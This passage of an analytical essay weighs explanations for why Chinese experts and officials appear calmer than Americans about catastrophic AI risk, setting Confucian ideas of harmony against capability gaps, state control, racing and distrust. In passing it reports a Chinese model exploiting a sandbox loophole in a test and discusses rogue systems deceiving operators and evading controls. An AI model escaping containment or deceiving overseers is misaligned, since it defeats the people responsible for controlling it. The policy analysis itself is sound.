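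The researchers suspect that the difference between China and Japan has more to do with products than with philosophy, because social chatbots are much more common in China. The Chinese chatbot Xiaoice has gained more than 600 million registered users since 2014. This would also explain why Chinese people expect to enjoy a chatbot's company, since many have presumably tried it.

South Korea fits the idea of a shared outlook somewhat better. Ge and colleagues cite a study in which Koreans and Japanese had a less human-centred view of a robot's mind than Germans and Americans. A defender of the Confucian explanation could also reasonably say that China, Korea and Japan took up Confucianism in different ways, so a common influence need not produce identical scores. But the explanation then becomes harder to test, because almost any pattern of results across the region would fit it.

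Ge and colleagues included African Americans because earlier research had found that they combine independent and interdependent views of the self. The African American respondents rated connection with AI higher than European Americans did, and nearly twice as many of them wanted an AI with feelings. A relational outlook may well explain this, but theirs did not come from Confucianism, so their results are harder to explain through Confucian ethics.

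## What Chinese developers and policy experts give as their reasons

Most people who answer surveys about AI have probably never had to think about whether it could kill everyone, but engineers and policy advisers have had more occasion to. In September 2026, while several American executives were calling for a slowdown, foreign newspapers printed some Chinese engineers' and policy advisers' explanations of why China seemed less alarmed. The explanations are brief and journalists chose which ones to print, but the people who gave them have opinions of AI that affect what China does with it.

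### Four answers in one newspaper report

The New York Times published the best-known set of reasons. Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* opens with Silicon Valley's nightmare of an AI that nobody can stop from launching a drone war. She writes that the response in Beijing could simply be to pull the plug, black out the internet and haul in the people responsible.

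Liang Fang, who heads AI safety at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, gave a cultural explanation. According to the Russian account in Minval, Liang said that Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity, in which people are part of nature. Liang reasoned that everything, including AI, comes from nature, so the Chinese tend to see technology as something to live alongside and not as a force that will destroy them.

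This is nearly the whole harmony explanation, from the classical idea to the lack of fear. But Liang counts AI as part of nature, whereas Bing Song treated it as not a natural development. The old idea of unity doesn't settle which of them is right, and even if Liang is, natural things such as earthquakes and smallpox can be dangerous. Liang was also describing Chinese culture in general. Someone who works on AI safety presumably worries about it more than most people do, so the remark is an expert's guess about why others are calm.

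The other answers in the report have nothing to do with philosophy. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety and human–computer interaction at Tsinghua University, said that people in the industry often ignore the debate about catastrophe. They think AI is still at a very early stage and concentrate on what it can do. Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), another Russian summary, attributes a political answer to the technology journalist Afra Wang. She pointed out that the Chinese authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity at once and take away people's phones, and asked how anyone would convince a party with that much power over people that something living in a computer is a threat. Many people in Chinese technology circles and the media dismiss the warnings as "fear marketing", a trick by American companies to slow down their Asian competitors.

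Wang and Cai can both be right, since a party official may trust that people can shut AI off while an engineer thinks no AI yet needs to be shut off. Neither has to see AI as a partner, and someone who relies on being able to shut it off sees it as something that might cause trouble.

### Engineers and the American lead

The Wall Street Journal, in a report also carried by Mint, found similar reasons among engineers at China's top laboratories. Some of them see an AI apocalypse as a problem for richer countries. They say their models trail American ones by months or more, and some add that the technology is too immature for an existential threat to be close.

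If Chinese laboratories are merely behind, the Americans may be right about what lies ahead, and the Chinese will meet it a little later. But if the technology is immature everywhere, the Americans are mistaken about their own models. Zilan Qian, the researcher who wrote about China's last bus, made the first claim when she told the Journal that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" than their Chinese counterparts. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating what their work does to society. That is a cultural reason of a sort, but it concerns laboratory habits, which a university course could change.

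Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026), which quotes him, argues that accelerating is the wrong answer in both countries. Huawei makes AI chips and would gain from a faster race, so Xu had a commercial reason to put it this way, although the gap in capability he describes is real.

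But it may not last. The columnist points to signs that Chinese developers are already meeting such risks. In a cybersecurity test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to the American firm Frontier Security. A recent paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, co-authored by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". The columnist also expects more trouble because nearly 1,000 large language models compete in China and the country's industry is investing much more in agents.

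The laboratories are also working on AI that improves itself, the technology that frightens many Americans most. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told his employees that the company would spend two years on it in a "Touch High Project". He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems reach their decisions, which nobody understands well. Tang was talking to his own staff, so he had less reason than an interviewee to explain China to foreigners, and he treated danger as an engineering problem that needed funding. The company might be exaggerating both the project and the safety spending to look ambitious, but it would be strange to promise billions for a danger that its employees considered foreign or absurd.

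Z.AI's plans make it harder to argue that only Americans are preoccupied with self-improvement. Chan agrees that Chinese companies are working on it, though he says they expect the dangerous moment to be far off. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's main AI standards body, which wrote in September 2026 of "a self-accelerating trend" that might outrun human control. MIRI is an American institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, so it is likely to pick out alarming passages, but the wording comes from the Chinese document.

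### Why executives say little

Chan observes that no founder of a Chinese AI company says superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, as Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015. The founders may be calm, but they also have good reasons to keep quiet. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter essay for an American think tank, argues that a Chinese developer's most pressing fear is breaking a rule, especially one about politically sensitive content. A company that breaks one could lose its future business, which is a more immediate danger than extinction. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks and doesn't publish the results.

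Lee describes the American debate as safety against speed and the Chinese one as control against speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator worry about losing control of information and social order. The planning and industry ministries want AI everywhere, and the government aims for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. People worried about extreme risks form a smaller group with much less authority than either camp. Lee also notes, as the China specialist Matt Sheehan had earlier, that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean preventing a runaway system or censoring jokes about the leadership.

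### The scientists who signed

In China, senior academics have been much more outspoken than executives and carry more weight with the government. Professors usually fill the advisory bodies there, whereas company bosses dominate the American debate. Sheehan (2024) discusses several of these academics in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*.

In 2021 Gao Wen, who heads a major Chinese AI laboratory and once led the Politburo's study session on AI, co-wrote a paper about artificial general intelligence. He and his co-authors described a system that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human minds, and argued that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao has since told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first, and in July 2024 he called artificial general intelligence a distant possibility. These views are consistent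 if he thinks the danger is grave but far off, which is close to what the engineers say.

Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. That October he, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned in a paper that unchecked AI could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

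One of his co-authors was Xue Lan, whose committee wrote the Ethical Norms of 2021, which include half a sentence on harmony and friendliness between humans and machines. The Norms are one of the official texts that people quote as evidence of Chinese ease with AI, but two years later Xue put his name to a warning of extinction. He may have changed his mind, or he may never have thought that the phrase about harmony ruled out disaster. Either way, his committee's wording is not a reliable guide to how much he fears AI.

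Shortly after the paper came out, Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. They signed a joint statement on reducing the risks of the most advanced AI. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that nobody developing AI should cross. This time the signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI. That May, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu also signed safety pledges for developers of the most advanced AI. Lee notes that it was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

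The organisers of such meetings invite people who already care about the subject, so the signatures cannot show how common the worry is. Guests may also agree to wording that pleases their hosts. Sheehan raises this doubt about the Chinese government, which had other reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023, chiefly the fear of losing its place in international discussions. The doubt is weaker for the scientists, because Gao and Yao had raised the danger at home before the dialogues began. A study from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the American research institute where Sheehan works, likewise describes the internationally connected experts behind China's new AI safety body as apparently sincere about catastrophic risk, though safety came second to economic growth.

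A defender of the harmony explanation might answer that these scientists have absorbed Western ideas. Yao did spend thirty years at American universities before returning to Beijing in 2004. But that would mean a Chinese scientist can learn to fear AI by reading and working with people who fear it, and many more Chinese people can now read them. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Western essays on AI safety are freely accessible in China, large technology and financial outlets cover them, and the state has not imposed a single official position on them. Access to these essays does not mean that readers agree with them.

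### Counting the reasons

Nine named people in these articles and interviews give a reason why concern in China is lower than in America or takes a different form.

| Who | Main reason | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Fang, Concordia AI | Unity of heaven and humanity | New York Times |
| Jie Cai, Tsinghua University | AI is at an early stage | New York Times |
| Afra Wang, journalist | The party's power over people and infrastructure | New York Times |
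| Kyle Chan, commentator | Little computing power, so the danger looks distant | New York Times |
| Zilan Qian, Oxford China Policy Lab | American laboratories are ahead and see more | Wall Street Journal |
| Eric Xu, Huawei | Chinese AI may be too weak to meet the risk | Reuters |
| Channing Lee, think-tank director | Regulators are the nearer threat | American newsletter |
| Selina Xu, technology analyst | Companies want profitable applications, and lack Silicon Valley's stories about AI | American podcast |
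| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | American laboratories grew out of a belief in superintelligence | American podcast |

Four of the nine say that the technology, or China's version of it, is not yet advanced enough to be frightening. Three give culture as a reason, but only Liang cites a Chinese idea. The other two, Selina Xu and Sheehan, talked mostly about American culture on a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American group critical of the technology industry. Xu said that people in Silicon Valley grew up on films such as *The Matrix* and *Her*, and that China has no equivalent of the Bay Area's talk of a "machine god". Sheehan traced the leading American companies to a founding belief that superintelligence would bring either enormous benefits or extinction, with the Terminator films as a background influence.

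On this account, American views of AI are unusual, and Chinese views need no special explanation. A country can lack stories like Frankenstein and The Terminator whether or not it has a Confucian tradition, so the account would explain optimism about AI in Brazil as well as in China. Sheehan also warned against overstating the contrast, since Chinese people read foreign science fiction too, and the founder of DeepSeek believes in artificial general intelligence much as Altman does.

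No developer gave a cultural reason. The Huawei chairman, the Journal's engineers and Tang Jie all talked about capabilities, and Liang, who did not, advises on safety. The person who gave the philosophical answer was speaking to an American newspaper, but most of the other eight were also speaking to Americans, so the audience alone doesn't explain that answer. The question may matter more, since asking why the Chinese differ from Americans invites an answer about China, while an engineer asked about his own model will probably talk about the model.

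Chinese experts don't always use the language of harmony with Americans. When the American senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan and Yi Zeng to discuss AI, they and the other guests compared its risks to those of nuclear weapons and pandemics, Pekingnology reports. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, where Liang works, told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA for *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". If Tse is right, the idea of the unity of heaven and humanity has not made Chinese experts much less worried about AI than American ones, though it might still affect how they talk about the risks.

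Nine people are too few for meaningful percentages, and people do not always know why they feel as they do. An engineer raised to see the world as one harmonious order might find AI unthreatening for that reason, yet say that AI is still at an early stage because that is the usual answer among engineers. Self-reports can't rule this out. It is more useful to ask how people's level of worry should change if each explanation were true.

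### Four rival explanations

The interviews contain four explanations, other than the Confucian tradition, of why China seems calm about an AI catastrophe. The first is that Chinese systems are not yet powerful enough to frighten their makers. The second is that people believe the government could stop a rogue system. The third is that people fear falling behind America more than they fear AI. The fourth is that people discount the warnings because they suspect the motives of the Americans giving them.

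| Explanation | Chinese models become as capable as American ones | An AI escapes its operators in China | Policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Worry rises, first among engineers | Worry rises sharply, because the danger has arrived | An end to American chip controls brings the worry forward |
| Confidence in state control | Little change while officials can shut systems down | Worry depends on how quickly officials contain it | Weaker supervision makes people more worried |
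| Race to catch up | Companies can afford more caution | New safety rules, but no slowdown | A binding deal with Washington quickly makes caution possible |
| Suspicion of American motives | Little change | Worry rises, because the news comes from home | American warnings gain credibility if America slows down first |
| Harmony | Little change, since a better machine can be a better partner | People try to mend the relationship | Little change |

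Of these reasons, the capability gap best fits what has happened so far. Concern among Chinese developers has become more visible as their models have improved, and DeepSeek, which warned about agents, builds them itself. But models everywhere improved over the same period and foreign incidents multiplied, so it is hard to separate the effect of a Chinese laboratory's own progress from the effect of news about AI elsewhere. A clearer test would be to compare Chinese laboratories with one another. If the capability gap is the reason, engineers at the strongest laboratories should worry most.

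Confidence in state control depends on the government being able to shut down a dangerous AI system. CNA points out that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Once thousands of people abroad have a copy, cutting the power to a Chinese city would do little to stop the model. The government would also have to notice the problem in time, which is difficult if the system deceives its operators. And if adoption of AI agents comes close to the government's goal for 2030, a blackout would stop much of the economy. The party may still be confident because it brought the internet under control when many foreigners thought it couldn't. But unlike the internet, a rogue AI system could act on its own to evade controls.

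The race to catch up explains behaviour better than belief does. Sheehan quotes a saying popular among Chinese policy advisers, that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The Journal reports that Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August 2026 Z.AI said that it had. Beijing's worry made it push for faster development, so an observer who measured concern by willingness to slow down would have recorded none. The same reasoning applies to Washington, where Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" before he met Xi in September. The two governments agreed to hold talks about superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but Lee notes that neither agreed to slow anything down.

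Plenty of evidence supports suspicion as an explanation. China Daily compared the proposal by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The charge of fear marketing is weaker than the charge of self-interest, because Anthropic has also warned of existential dangers in its share prospectus, where frightening investors could cost it money. However, investors could also take such a warning as a sign that the product is valuable.

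People can also distrust the Americans and still believe that AI is dangerous. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a report for the Global Times, Chinese experts accuse Washington of anxiety about China and argue against its race mind-set on the grounds that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks of AI disappear. Tsinghua CISS says that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts on loss of control have continued quietly even when political relations were at their worst.

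These explanations overlap, and one official could hold all four. The capability gap and confidence in the state would make a person less afraid, while the race and distrust of America would lead a frightened person to keep developing AI anyway, or to keep quiet about the fear.

### Three years and an old tradition

Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or officials shared Western concerns about extreme risks from AI, but that there was now mounting evidence that they did. Chinese discussion had grown quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full day of talks on the safety of the most advanced AI, and in July 2024 the party's leaders called for oversight systems to make AI safe. That September the regulator published its first account of machines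 competing with people for control. A year later, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern over loss of control in the updated version of that document, which they read as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. The regulator's 2026 text and Qiushi's warning about human survival followed.

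If Confucian tradition kept Chinese experts calm about AI, they should have stayed calm, because the tradition did not change in those years. Something else must explain the shift. Several changes may have contributed: chatbots and agents became far more capable, AI systems began to break out of their tests, and Western arguments reached more Chinese readers. According to the Carnegie study, the British summit and the 2023 statement on extinction risk also made AI safety respectable as a policy priority in China.

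The party has promoted traditional culture more and more openly since 2013, and experts' concern about AI rose while it was doing so. A revival of tradition could in theory change opinions within a few years, but if more Confucianism meant less fear of AI, experts' concern should have fallen over this period.

A better reply is that culture sets the baseline from which worry rises or falls. Suppose that 10 per cent of Chinese experts and 40 per cent of American experts put loss of control among the gravest risks, and that three years later the figures are 35 and 65. Events raised both by 25 points, but culture might explain the 30-point gap that remains. Change over time therefore does not refute this version of the claim. However, other differences between the countries also lasted through those years and might explain the gap, including the American lead, the strength of the Chinese state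 and the desire to catch up. Culture would be a much more convincing explanation if the gap remained after Chinese laboratories drew level and the state loosened its hold.

Culture might also determine which risks people notice. Chan lists the current worries of Chinese policymakers: deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that contradict the official position on Taiwan, psychological dependence on AI, harm to children, and unrest that could topple the party. A tradition that puts family and social order first would lead people to notice several of these before they thought about superintelligence. It would also explain why the Confucian scholars Song interviewed were alarmed about elder care. Lee explains the political worries more simply, by the party's desire to stay in power. That accounts well for the worry about deepfakes of Xi Jinping, but less well for concern about a lonely teenager attached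 to a chatbot, who is no danger to the party. Rules to protect such teenagers are the best evidence of a Confucian influence on Chinese AI policy, but they come from fear of AI as a companion rather than fear of catastrophe.
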